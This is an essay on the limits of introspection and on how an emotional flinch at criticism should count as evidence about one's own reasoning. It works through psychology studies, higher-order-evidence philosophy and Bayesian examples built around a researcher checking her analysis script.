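The best-known evidence against the reliability of self-observation comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers suggested that position had influenced them, almost everyone denied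 it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought the interviewer was mad.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their judgments usually don't observe the cause. They pick a plausible one, much as an outsider would. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and rate her in several ways. The files varied in five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who hadn't seen a file, guessed how much such details would influence someone's ratings.

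When the women explained their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, their answers closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of 0.94, but the outsiders' answers did too, with 0.98. When the women explained how much they had liked her, the correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about the same. So an accurate explanation doesn't show that someone has observed their own thinking, because they may just know what usually influences people.

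Another of their experiments is closer to the researcher's situation. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act cold and strict, with the same accent. Those who saw the cold version liked him less, and most of them also found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and said his accent had made them like him less. The researcher could likewise blame her annoyance on the weakness of her colleague's point, when the point seems weak to her only because she is annoyed.

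People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their views on busing children to integrate schools racially. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups in which a student working for the experimenters argued persuasively against the others. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. When the experimenters asked them to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check, these students on average remembered having opposed it all along. Signs that people look for in the evening may be unreliable for this reason. By then, the researcher may sincerely remember that she already doubted her colleague's programming before lunch. A note she made at the table would be more reliable.

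Nisbett and Wilson did accept that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they have, and that people know more about their own emotions than an observer does. So the researcher can be fairly confident that she felt a jolt when her colleague mentioned the script, but she should be much less confident about why. Fear of a public correction, irritation at his tone, or too much coffee would each explain it, and each explanation would sound equally natural to her once she had thought of it.

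Their more sweeping conclusions have drawn a lot of criticism. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that they reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether shoppers knew the cause of their choice, not whether they could observe themselves choosing.

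Another problem has emerged since 1977, which is that Nisbett and Wilson drew heavily on experiments whose effects may be unreliable. These experiments were about cognitive dissonance and about people who blame a pill for their feelings. In one, people who could blame a pill for their symptoms accepted much stronger electric shocks, but only 3 of the 12 interviewed said they had thought of the pill as a cause. If effects like this are real, the other nine were unaware of what had influenced them. But if they are as fragile as the large replication of the essay experiments suggests, some people who denied any influence may have been right.

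Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that their studies didn't show that people could never observe their own thinking accurately. To show that, they said, an experimenter would have to interrupt people in the middle of a thought, tell them to pay close attention to it, and coach them in introspection beforehand. They considered such procedures remote from everyday life, but people who use trigger-action plans and tallies are trying to do almost exactly this. The shoppers had no warning or training, so their failure doesn't show that practice can't help.

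### Why people think they have less to notice than others

Someone who looks inward and finds no sign of bias may conclude that there isn't any. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, including the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. Because Stanford students may in fact reason better than average, a second group of 30 compared themselves with their classmates. They still rated themselves as less susceptible, though the gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85). Travellers at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than other travellers there.

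The students did rate themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings, either while they happen or when the deadline passes. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to train themselves to notice flinches, since it suggests that people can admit a weakness once they have caught themselves showing it. But when other raters judged a longer list of biases, the less noticeable ones were mostly also the less flattering ones, so it is difficult to tell whether vanity or lack of awareness keeps people from admitting them.

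A follow-up experiment suggests that lack of awareness is a large part of the problem. People who had rated themselves as better than average read about how the tendency to do this could have affected their ratings, and still insisted that they had been accurate and objective.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler proposed an explanation in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). People look for bias in themselves by searching their thoughts and motives, but they rely more on behavior when judging others. Because bias mostly works outside awareness, they find nothing in themselves and take this as evidence that they are fair. Pronin and Kugler call this the *introspection illusion*. They also found that students who had first read an article about unconscious influences no longer claimed to be less biased than others. But agreeing that one is probably as biased as other people is easier than noticing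 the bias as it happens.

Pronin offers a second explanation in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*. People tend to assume they see things as they are, so when someone disagrees, they conclude the other person must be biased.

Part of the blind spot may come from how researchers ask about it. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the usual gap in two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases. But they point out that participants first read that psychologists have found people to be biased in a certain way, and then rate the average person. Participants can reasonably repeat what they just read, but it tells them much less about themselves. Of the three explanations the researchers tested, including the introspection illusion, this effect of the survey wording received the most support. So the surveys probably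 exaggerate how much more objective people think they are. The results still don't show that people are good at detecting their own biases, and even someone who is modest about their objectivity can miss an emotional reaction.

The introspection illusion is a particular risk for people who practise noticing. After a few months of counting flinches, the researcher might reasonably believe that she has become good at noticing them. If she then felt nothing when a colleague criticised her work, she might be more certain than a beginner that she was judging him fairly. A useful check is whether she opened the script, regardless of what she remembers feeling.

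### When the body reacts and the person doesn't report it

An experiment on self-deception offers striking evidence that people can miss their own reactions. In 1979 the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim recorded people reading aloud, then played them short clips of their own voice and other voices and asked which were their own. They also measured changes in skin conductance, which tend to be larger when people hear themselves. Some participants failed to recognise their own voice, but their skin still responded as though they had. In a second experiment, people who had just failed at a task recognised their own voice less often than people who had just succeeded. Gur and Sackeim took these results to mean that participants knew at some level whose voice it was, but were motivated not to know it consciously.

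This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected that a change in skin conductance doesn't show that someone believes they are hearing their own voice, because the nervous system may respond to a familiar sound before the person has formed a belief about it. In 1983 Douglas and Gibbins found a similar mismatch when people listened to the voices of acquaintances, which they had no obvious reason to avoid recognising. So the experiment shows that people can react physically to a voice they fail to identify, but it gives only weak evidence that they fail to identify it in order to protect themselves. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn reach a similar judgment about the wider field. They say it is controversial whether people succeed in blocking out unwanted thoughts and feelings, and that a more common obstacle to self-knowledge is that much of the mind is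 simply inaccessible.

People's reports and bodily measures also disagree when there is nothing to recognise. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which researchers recorded people's behaviour or bodily responses and also asked how they felt. In one, people agreed to take a second series of painful shocks. Those given only a flimsy reason showed smaller skin responses than those given a good one, but didn't report significantly less pain. In most of the experiments, the treatment changed people's behaviour or bodily responses without reliably changing what they said they felt. Nisbett and Wilson asked the researchers how closely the two kinds of measure agreed within each experiment. Only three still had the data and could answer, and all three had found correlations close to zero.

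These results are in some tension with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know their emotions fairly well. One explanation is that the feelings were mild and the questions crude, so the answers missed real differences. Another is that bodily responses and feelings are only loosely connected, in which case neither can be used to test the other. Croyle and Cooper's students showed arousal on skin measures without changing their opinions, so a bodily response doesn't always come with a change in judgment either.

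The mismatch seems to be larger in some people than in others. Also in 1979, Weinberger, Schwartz and Davidson studied men who reported little anxiety. Some also scored high on a questionnaire that measures how much people tend to present themselves in a flattering light. When completing emotionally loaded phrases, these men showed more stress in their heart rate, skin responses and muscle tension than the other men who reported little anxiety. Men like these would probably write very few cards and record very low tallies, and they might learn more from checking their shoulders and breathing than from asking themselves how they feel.

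A wristband that measured skin conductance might catch some reactions that the researcher misses, but it would also respond to climbing stairs, drinking coffee and hearing her colleague's good news about his grant. It couldn't identify the thought behind a reaction, so she would still need to notice what she was thinking about. Her note should record only what she noticed: "He said the script may count some children twice. My stomach tightened, and I asked about his grant." If she writes "I got defensive because I'm afraid of looking careless", she has added a theory. The theory may be good, but when she rereads the note a month later, she is likely to remember it as something she observed.

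## What the reaction is evidence of

The tutoring researcher wrote in her note from lunch that her stomach tightened and that she asked about the grant. She shouldn't ignore this reaction when she decides whether to change her mind about the study, because it may mean that she hasn't been thinking clearly. But it isn't evidence that the script is wrong, since the script counts children the same way however she feels about it.

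*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how reliable one's reasoning is, rather than about the question itself. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses a patient, prescribes a treatment, and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness, but he knows that tired people make mistakes, so he should be less sure of his diagnosis until he has rechecked it. Christensen also mentions a judge who withdraws from a case because she has an emotional stake in it and knows that her feelings may distort what seems just to her. The researcher is in much the same position as the judge.

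### From the flinch to the conclusion

The argument for treating a flinch as higher-order evidence runs as follows:

1. The researcher flinched because she finds a possible error unpleasant to think about.
2. People who find an answer unpleasant tend to reason less reliably about it.
3. So the flinch makes it more likely that her reasoning about the script was biased.
4. The less reliable her reasoning was, the less confident she should be in a conclusion that rests on it.

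The first premise may be false on any given day, since too much coffee or her colleague's tone could also have caused the jolt. The argument only requires flinches to be more common when people reason in a biased way than when they don't. Engelmann's experiments give the second premise fairly good support, since most people, though not all, judged threatening patterns less accurately than harmless ones.

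Philosophers disagree mainly about the fourth premise. Christensen defends it with an example. A man is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and he correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that they put a drug in the man's coffee that makes 80% of people get such logic puzzles wrong while feeling perfectly normal. Christensen thinks the man should now be much less confident in his answer, even if he happens to be immune and reasoned flawlessly. The man can't argue that he must be immune because his answer is right, since people affected by the drug say the same thing.

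The researcher would be mistaken to dismiss the jolt because she thinks the script is sound. The jolt gives her grounds to doubt the reasoning behind that judgment. She has to put that reasoning partly aside, which Christensen calls *bracketing*, and ask how often someone in her position is right.

The drawback of bracketing is that if she did check the script properly, taking the flinch seriously will make her less confident of something true. Some philosophers think this drawback is too serious to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes their views using a pilot who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her thinking without her feeling it. At that altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time. On the "steadfast" view, she should stay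 confident, because her instruments do show enough fuel. "Level-splitters" think she should stay confident about the fuel while also believing that her instruments probably don't justify that confidence.

Both views are hard to accept if you imagine being a passenger. But a better objection to bracketing comes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. If people who learn that they may be biased only have to lower their confidence, that seems too lenient on someone who reasoned carelessly. Christensen answers that someone who did every step properly is still more rational than someone who made a mistake and then lowered their confidence. So the researcher still needs to open the script, even after becoming a little less sure.

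Higher-order evidence also matters more to some people than to others. A friend who hears about the drugged coffee but drank none of it has no reason to doubt her own answer to the puzzle. Similarly, the researcher's colleague can read the script and count the children without considering the researcher's flinch. But a co-author who has never read the script, and trusts it because the researcher said "I checked that", has as much reason to worry about the flinch as the researcher does.

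### How much one flinch should change

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the researcher has already taken account of what her colleague told her about the script. She thinks there is a 20% chance that her wishes have biased her reasoning about it. If her reasoning is sound, she should be 90% confident that the script is free of the error, since careful people miss things too. If it is biased, she should be only 60% confident. Overall, her confidence before considering the flinch should be

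0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

Now suppose that people flinch on 60% of the occasions when their reasoning is biased and on 25% of the occasions when it isn't. Out of 100 occasions like this one, she would reason in a biased way on 20 and flinch on 12 of them. She would reason soundly on the other 80 and flinch on 20 of those. So she would flinch 32 times in all, and her reasoning would be biased on 12 of those 32 occasions, or 37.5%. After a flinch, her confidence should be

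0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 60% ≈ 79%.

The flinch almost doubles the chance of bias but lowers her confidence that the script was fine by only five points. This is partly because most of her flinches happen when her reasoning is sound, and partly because biased reasoning often reaches the right answer. Even if the flinch proved that she was biased, her confidence should fall only to 60%.

The chance of an error has risen from 16% to 21%, which is enough to justify checking the script. That is an increase of about a third, her colleague is still reusing the data, and the check would take her perhaps an hour.

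Someone who had never considered that she might be biased would fall from 90% to 79%. More than half of that fall comes from admitting that she is sometimes biased, which she could have done without flinching.

### Russell's test and the dragon in the garage

This calculation assumes that the researcher's flinch is evidence about the script only through what it shows about her reasoning. That may be wrong. Perhaps she half remembers that, the night before a deadline, she changed the line that counts children, and the memory made her stomach tighten before she could put it into words.

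In *An Outline of Intellectual Rubbish* (1943), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that if a contrary opinion makes you angry, you know at some level that you have no good grounds for your own. He pointed out that people pity someone who believes that two and two are five, or that Iceland is on the equator. They save their anger for subjects like theology, where he thought there was only opinion. He advised readers to be on their guard when they get angry, because they will probably find that their belief goes further than the evidence.

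The advice is better than the theory behind it. People are usually calm about arithmetic because they rarely lose anything when a stranger gets a sum wrong. But a customer who is owed £40 will get angry if the cashier insists that twenty and twenty make thirty, even though the customer has no doubts about the sum. Anger may therefore show only that people care about a question, as Zuwerink and Devine's study of irritation also suggests. People tend to care about religion and politics, where evidence is often thin, which would explain why Russell's test seems to work.

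Even if Russell was right, his test is mostly a test of the reasoning, because a belief held for no good reason can still be true. Someone who notices her anger and finds she has no good reasons for her belief should go back to what she would have thought without the bad ones. For the researcher, that might be an estimate based on the share of scripts like hers that contain such an error.

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *Belief in Belief*, using a story from the astronomer Carl Sagan. A man says he has a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, he says it makes no sound. When they suggest throwing flour into the air to show its outline, he replies at once that flour passes through it. Someone who expected a dragon would be happy to throw the flour. Yudkowsky argues that the man must have an accurate picture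 of his garage somewhere in his mind, since he knows in advance exactly which results he will have to explain away.

If this is right, a person's excuses can be evidence about the world as well as about their reasoning. Suppose the researcher's colleague offers to compare the number of rows in her data with the number of children in the programme. Before he does, she says the numbers won't match because of how the schools kept their records, which suggests that part of her expects a mismatch.

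But she may also know the data well. If two schools did register some children twice, an honest expert would mention it before the count. People can also predict unwelcome evidence without believing what it suggests, as a lawyer does when preparing an innocent client for the prosecution's questions. The man with the dragon is more suspicious because he has an excuse for every test and never proposes a test himself. The researcher can check whether she is doing the same by naming a result that would convince her there was an error. If she can't think of one, her excuses are a bad sign.

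A flinch is weaker evidence than a prepared excuse because it is less specific. The excuse about flour matches what would happen in a garage with no dragon, while a tight stomach could have almost any cause. Yudkowsky suggests that the man may flinch because he fears ridicule, or because he likes to think of himself as the dragon's discoverer. In either case, the flinch would feel much the same whether or not he secretly knew the garage had no dragon.

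The researcher can allow for hidden knowledge by adjusting the numbers. In the first calculation, she would flinch on 42.5% of the occasions when the script contains the error and on 30% of those when it doesn't, simply because errors are more common when her reasoning is biased. Suppose half-memories of real mistakes raise the first figure to 50%. Her confidence after a flinch should then be

0.84 × 0.3 / (0.84 × 0.3 + 0.16 × 0.5) ≈ 76%.

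This already includes the effect of bias, so the hidden knowledge accounts for only about three of the eight points she loses. She would drop to 50% only if flinches were more than five times as common with an error as without one.

Nobody knows the real rates, and they surely differ between people. The researcher could estimate her own by recording, each time someone questions her work, whether she flinched and whether the criticism turned out to be right. She would have to include the times she felt nothing. If she remembers only the flinches that led her to find a mistake, she will think flinches are much better evidence than they are.

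### False alarms

If flinches are higher-order evidence, they should matter less when people have good grounds for a belief that don't depend on how they feel, or when something other than motivated reasoning explains the feeling.

Suppose someone tells the researcher's department that she was drunk at a conference she didn't attend, and she is furious. Russell's test absurdly implies that she is subconsciously aware of having no good reason to think she wasn't there. Her reaction should lower her confidence only slightly. If she should be 99.9% sure when her reasoning is sound and 99% sure even when it is biased, the same flinch lowers her confidence from 99.7% to 99.6%.

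In experiments, anger at an accusation was a sign of innocence. DeCelles, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Anger Damns the Innocent*, asked people to recall being accused of wrongdoing. Those who recalled a false accusation said they had been angrier than those who recalled a true one, whether the matter was serious or trivial. The researchers also gave people an easy editing task, such as capitalising letters, or a hard one, deleting all the adverbs. They then accused everyone of not following the instructions and threatened to withhold a $2 bonus. People who had done the task properly reported more anger than people who hadn't.

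This gives the researcher little reassurance when her colleague questions the script. In their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, DeCelles and colleagues point out that their conclusion depends on accused people knowing whether they are innocent. Someone who was never at the conference knows that, but the researcher only believes that her script is sound. She would be just as indignant if she were wrong.

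Disgust at a cruel proposal is different because the feeling may be part of how people recognise cruelty. Suppose a hospital manager suggests saving money by giving fewer painkillers to patients with dementia, since they rarely complain. Anyone who recoils from this has probably understood it. They can also explain that it is wrong because the patients would be in pain. Checking whether people can point to a harm like this is useful because many have also felt disgust at things that hurt nobody, such as interracial marriage.

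However, the manager also made a factual claim, that the plan would save money, and disgust has no bearing on whether that is true. Someone disgusted by the plan would find it convenient if it were also expensive, and if they conclude that it is expensive without looking at the costs, they are engaging in wishful thinking. Their disgust is therefore a reason to recheck the costs, though not to reconsider whether the plan is cruel.

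Panic is the clearest example of a false alarm. Some people with anxiety disorders take their anxiety as evidence that they are in danger, which makes them more anxious. *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology* (Gangemi, Dahò and Mancini, 2021) describes an experiment by Arntz and colleagues in which people rated how dangerous various stories were. In some versions of one story, a crowded lift got stuck and people fainted, and in others nothing dangerous happened. Some versions ended with "Suddenly you become very anxious." Patients with anxiety disorders rated the stories as more dangerous when they included the anxiety, even if the story had nothing to do with their own disorder. People without a disorder mostly based their ratings on what happened in the lift, although a later study found some of the same tendency in healthy people.

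*Is there evidence that emotional reasoning processing underlies emotional disorders in adults?* (Paredes-Mealla, Martínez-Borba and colleagues, 2022) found only nine studies of emotional reasoning in adults with emotional disorders. The studies linked it with more severe anxiety but not with depression. In a study of 36 patients, therapy reduced anxiety, but the only rating that changed reliably was how incompetent the situation made them feel. Some people may therefore keep treating anxiety as a sign of danger even after they have become less anxious.

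This is a serious warning for anyone who uses flinches as clues, because "I feel anxious, so something must be wrong" is the same inference the patients made. Suppose someone flinches 90% of the time when there is a real error and 85% of the time when there isn't. If they were 84% confident that there was no error, a flinch should lower their confidence only to 83%. Someone who panics often already has plenty of alarms, and would probably do better to learn how often they are false.

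Tiredness can also produce irritation. Krizan and Hisler (2018), in *Sleepy anger*, randomly assigned 142 people to keep their usual hours or sleep less for two nights, then had them rate products while listening to unpleasant noise. According to Florida Tech's *370 Sleep & Anger*, the group that slept less went to bed two hours later than usual, got up two hours earlier, and became angrier. Milder sleep loss may matter less. In *Consecutive Nights of Moderate Sleep Loss Does Not Affect Mood*, 115 healthy young men spent between five and nine hours in bed each night for a week. Those who had five hours were more fatigued than those who had nine, but no angrier.

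If the researcher slept badly, her irritation with her colleague is weaker evidence that she fears what he said. But she can't dismiss it completely, because it may be a sign of tiredness, and tired people make more mistakes even when they have no motive to deceive themselves. In that case she should go to bed and open the script in the morning.

Finally, the researcher's fear may be accurate. She could lose a grant over a correction, and some of her colleagues really would think less of her. Her fear is evidence of these consequences, but she would fear them just as much if the script were fine. They also give her a motive, which she can take into account before she feels anything. If the grant raises her chance of biased reasoning from 20% to 40%, her confidence should fall from 84% to 78%, slightly more than it fell because of the flinch. This is why a judge with a stake in a case withdraws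 without waiting to see whether the evidence makes her uncomfortable.

### When there is no reaction

If a flinch lowers the researcher's confidence, the absence of one should raise it a little. The table shows how her 84% would change under different assumptions about when people react.

| Assumption | Reaction when there is an error | Reaction when there is none | Confidence after a reaction | Confidence after no reaction |
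| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flinches reflect only biased reasoning | 42.5% | 30% | 79% | 86% |
| They also reflect half-memories of real errors | 50% | 30% | 76% | 88% |
| The person flinches at almost any criticism | 90% | 85% | 83% | 89% |
| Being wrongly accused makes people angrier | 40% | 50% | 87% | 81% |

For a person who flinches at almost everything, staying calm is more informative than flinching because it is rarer. The last row fits the experiments on false accusations, and in that case a reaction should make the person slightly *more* confident.

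But the last column is calculated as if people notice every reaction. Suppose the researcher's flinches reflect only biased reasoning and she notices 40% of them, the same rate as in the earlier example of her defensive replies. If she notices nothing, her confidence should then rise only from 84% to about 85%.

Some people would learn even less from feeling calm. Myers and Derakshan (2015), in *The relationship between two types of impaired emotion processing*, studied "repressors", people like Weinberger's men, whose bodies showed stress that they didn't report. Repressors score low on anxiety and high on defensiveness, and may make up as much as 20% of the general population. On a questionnaire, the repressors reported less difficulty recognising and describing their feelings than any other group of students. But two raters who listened to recorded interviews with 50 of the students, without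 knowing which group anyone was in, judged that the repressors had far more difficulty than students who were low on both anxiety and defensiveness (46 against 19 on the raters' scale).

The groups were small, and the theory's claims about bodily responses are less settled. *Repressive and vigilant coping styles in stress and relaxation* found that people with different coping styles differed at rest but did not respond differently to stress. Still, a person who is proud of never getting defensive shouldn't treat that as evidence of being fair.

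If the researcher stays calm while reading the script line by line, that is mildly reassuring. But if she feels nothing six months later because she hasn't been thinking about the script, her calm isn't evidence either way.

### Other people's defensiveness

Outside listeners could hear something that the repressors didn't report, so other people may be better at spotting a person's defensiveness than that person is. But they are mistaken if they treat the defensiveness as proof that they are right.

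Sigmund Freud's patients often rejected what he told them about their childhoods. A critic complained that he played by the rule "Heads I win, tails you lose", because he took a patient's agreement as evidence that he was right and treated disagreement as resistance, which he also counted as evidence that he was right.

Treating both "yes" and "no" as support for an interpretation can't be good reasoning, whatever one thinks of psychoanalysis, because an answer can support a theory only if some other answer would have counted against it. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure of an interpretation and would be 70% sure after hearing either answer. Then he should already be 70% sure before he asks.

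Freud (1937), in *Constructions in Analysis*, largely accepted the logic and denied that he broke the rule. He wrote that a patient's "no" is compatible with a correct interpretation but is "no evidence" that it is correct. He didn't take "yes" at face value either, since agreeing could help a patient keep a truth hidden for longer. He looked for indirect signs, such as new memories, a revealing slip of the tongue, or the remark "I've never thought of that". If the patient showed no reaction and nothing further developed, Freud concluded that he had made a mistake.

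Freud's rules allowed, in principle, for an interpretation to be wrong, but they still favoured the analyst. He decided which remarks counted as confirmation, and one of them, "I've never thought of that", may be a polite response to a strange idea. He thought that "no" was rarely legitimate disagreement and was most safely read as a sign that the interpretation was incomplete. He also held that some patients, such as those with a strong sense of guilt, get worse when an interpretation is right and stay the same when it is wrong. But such a patient might equally get worse on hearing something hurtful and false.

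People also argue this way without training in psychoanalysis. Suppose the researcher's colleague says, "You're being defensive, so there must be an error." If she denies it, she sounds more defensive, and if she falls silent, he may think she has no answer. She can also reason this way about herself. If she treats a flinch as a sign of bias and no flinch as a sign of deeper bias, no amount of checking will satisfy her.

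DeCelles and colleagues found that observers treat anger as a sign of guilt. They showed almost 2,000 people clips from *Judge Faith*, a television show in which people argue their cases before a judge. The angrier the accused person seemed, the guiltier viewers thought they were. In another study, people read about a man named Andrew Smith, whom the police suspected of armed robbery. Readers thought he was more likely to be guilty if he reacted with anger, or even mild irritation, than if he stayed calm, and most likely to be guilty if he didn't testify. Fraud investigators and auditors, who judge such cases as part of their job, also took anger as a sign of guilt. Falsely accused people tend to be angrier than guilty people, so these observers were drawing the wrong conclusion.

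The researcher's colleague has further reasons to be cautious. She knows that her stomach tightened when he mentioned the script, but he sees only a short answer and a change of subject, which could mean that she was bored or in a hurry. If he accuses her of bad faith, he may cause the irritation that he then treats as evidence of it. He also has a motive to blame the disagreement on her weakness, because doing so is pleasant and spares him from considering whether his point was any good.

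If he is right that she is biased, he has a reason to stop relying on her word that she checked the script. But her bias doesn't change the script, and he has a copy, so he can count the children himself.

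## Finding the feared consequence and separating it from the facts

The researcher could count the children too. If she keeps putting it off, she is probably afraid of more than a wrong number. In a 2016 essay, Salamon argued that people in this position should find out what they fear before forcing themselves to look.

She tells a story about a girl who wants to be a writer and shows her teacher something she has written. The teacher says the girl has misspelt "ocean" as "oshun". "No I didn't!" says the girl. The teacher explains the spelling rule and adds that it hurts to notice mistakes, but she did make one. The girl bursts into tears and hides in a closet, insisting that she didn't misspell the word and she can too be a writer.

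Salamon thinks the girl is treating three questions as one: whether she spelled the word correctly, whether she can write, and whether she may keep trying to become a writer. A *bucket error* is the mistake of treating separate questions as one, so that accepting an answer to the first seems to force an answer to the others. The name comes from picturing the mind as a row of buckets, each collecting the evidence on one question.

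This makes the girl's denial less foolish than it looks. If she accepted the spelling mistake while the three questions still shared a bucket, she would give up writing over one word, a far worse mistake than writing "oshun". CFAR's *Bucket Errors*, a handbook chapter that retells the story and names the girl Sally, says that "the flinch is not the error". The error is treating the three questions as one, and flinching limits the damage until she can separate them.

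Salamon had noticed herself doing something similar in 2008. She was trying to save money but wanted a pizza, and she felt an urge to buy it quickly, before she could think about the cost. Part of her seemed to expect that thinking about the cost would force her to say no, even if buying the pizza was the better choice. She promised herself that she would buy it if she still wanted it after thinking, and her resistance to thinking about the cost vanished immediately.

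The pizza example is a single case, so it isn't much evidence. Salamon says her account of what causes such cases is mostly guesswork, and CFAR says the idea has no formal research behind it, although it seemed right to most of its former participants. The idea also can't explain every case, since people in Engelmann's shock experiment had no second question to confuse with the first and still leaned towards the harmless answer.

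### Asking what would be bad about knowing

Salamon's procedure has five steps:

1. Ask what would be bad about taking in the information. The answer is often concrete, such as "I'd have to feel bad about all the time I wasted."
2. If no answer comes, imagine a button that will make you take the information in. Reach for it, count down from three, and tell yourself you really will press it unless you have an objection. A worry, a word or an image may flash up. If you get only a bad feeling, try out guesses about its cause and notice whether one of them makes the feeling briefly more vivid.
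3. List the decisions that the information doesn't force, and promise yourself time to get each of them right.
4. Check whether the thought is still unpleasant. If it is, look for another feared consequence and repeat.
5. Once it isn't, think the question through bit by bit.

The researcher asks what would be bad about finding an error, and answers at once that it would prove she is careless. She reminds herself that it wouldn't, but she still doesn't want to open the folder. So she imagines a button that opens the script, and starts to count. At "two" she pictures the head teacher of a school that gave up its music lessons to pay for the tutoring. She hadn't realised that this was on her mind. Now she can write down the questions she was treating as one:

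| Question | What would answer it | What a counting error would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the script count some children twice? | Comparing the rows with the list of children | That it does |
| Did the tutoring raise reading scores? | Running the analysis again without the duplicates | Nothing yet, because the effect could shrink, vanish or grow |
| Does she owe the journal a correction? | How much the published figures change | That she does, if they change noticeably |
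| Is she careless? | Her record over many scripts | A little |
| Did the school waste its money? | The new analysis, and how its own pupils did | Nothing yet |

The questions aren't fully independent, which is why CFAR suggests imagining little pipes between the buckets. Suppose she has written 40 scripts and knows of errors in two of them. An error in one more would raise her known error rate from 5% to 7.5%. That is some evidence of carelessness, but much less than she feared when she refused to look.

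The promise in the third step has to be one Salamon would keep, and she would have bought the pizza. She says that in such cases she tries to follow whatever regular policy would let information move freely in her head. If she used the promise as a trick, she would presumably stop believing it.

Salamon gives the example of someone who fears finding mistakes in some forms because they would have to redo them. They can tell themselves that they could always choose not to. That may be harmless with one's own forms, but the researcher shouldn't calm herself by deciding that she needn't publish a correction, because other people rely on her figures. She can honestly promise herself that she won't have to decide tonight how to word the correction or whom to tell first.

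### Putting a vague feeling into words

Salamon's second step borrows from Focusing, a technique that the philosopher and psychologist Eugene Gendlin developed. According to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, hundreds of hours of recorded psychotherapy suggested that clients who turned inward in a particular way made progress, while those who didn't remained stuck. Gendlin looked for a way to teach the stuck clients to turn inward in the same way.

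CFAR's *Focusing* illustrates the difference with two clients who have quarrelled with their mothers. One keeps correcting herself, saying it was a fight, or not exactly a fight, and that it was about the dishes, or at least started there. The other has a finished story in which her mother makes unreasonable demands. Gendlin thought the hesitant client was more likely to improve, because she was comparing her words with something she felt but couldn't yet express.

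Gendlin (2016), in *Experiential Focusing and Psychotherapy*, defines a *felt sense* as "a holistic sense of a problem or unresolved situation" that forms when someone attends to how their body feels from inside. A *handle* is a word, phrase or image that fits the felt sense. In CFAR's shortened version of the technique, people sit comfortably, spend a minute or two noticing their bodily sensations, and choose one problem. They try a handle, return their attention to the sensation, and wait, often for thirty seconds or more, to see whether it changes. If the handle fits only partly, they keep the part that fits and try again. A good fit often brings a click or a sense of release, and the sensation may fade.

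The researcher might begin with "I'm afraid there's an error" and find that her stomach stays just as tight. "I'm afraid he thinks I'm careless" seems closer. When she tries "I told those schools it worked", the tightness gets worse and then eases.

CFAR warns that a handle can describe a feeling accurately even when the belief behind the feeling is false. If the researcher feels that she has betrayed the schools, she still has to find out whether the tutoring worked. Nisbett and Wilson's studies raise a further doubt, because the click when a handle seems to fit may only be the feeling of having found a plausible explanation.

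This matters less for Salamon's purpose than for a therapist's. The researcher can name the wrong fear and still get what she needs, as long as she deals with it and then opens the script. But the technique has done harm if the click makes her feel so much better that she goes to bed without opening it.

Some people have more reason to be careful with Focusing. One reader of the chapter, a former Mormon, said it resembled how he used to seek guidance from the Spirit of God. A friend of his, also a former Mormon, thought it unsafe for people who had learned to fear certain thoughts as sinful, because it brought them too close to emotional reasoning. For them, a strong bodily "no" may reflect only what they were taught. CFAR also tells beginners not to start with anything large or traumatic. If a feeling threatens to overwhelm them, they can describe it with more distance, changing "rage" to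 "I'm feeling rage" and then to "something in me is feeling rage".

### What therapy research has measured

Gendlin and his colleagues developed the Experiencing Scale to measure how deeply clients explore their feelings. Trained raters listen to a session or read a transcript and score the client's statements from 1 to 7. At stage 1 the client talks about outside events with no personal involvement. At stage 3 they briefly describe how they reacted, and at stage 5 they pose a problem about their own feelings and begin to explore it. At stage 7 they move easily from one insight to the next. Researchers usually record the most common score and the highest one.

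Clients who score higher on the experiencing scale tend to do somewhat better in therapy. Yeryomenko (2012), in *Does the depth of client experiencing predict good psychotherapy outcomes?*, combined 11 studies with 458 clients and found a correlation of 0.24 between outcomes and the highest score during the main phase of therapy. The version Pascual-Leone and Yeryomenko published in 2016 found an overall correlation of 0.25. The correlation was weaker for outcomes that clients reported themselves, about 0.19 according to Yim, Muran and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*.

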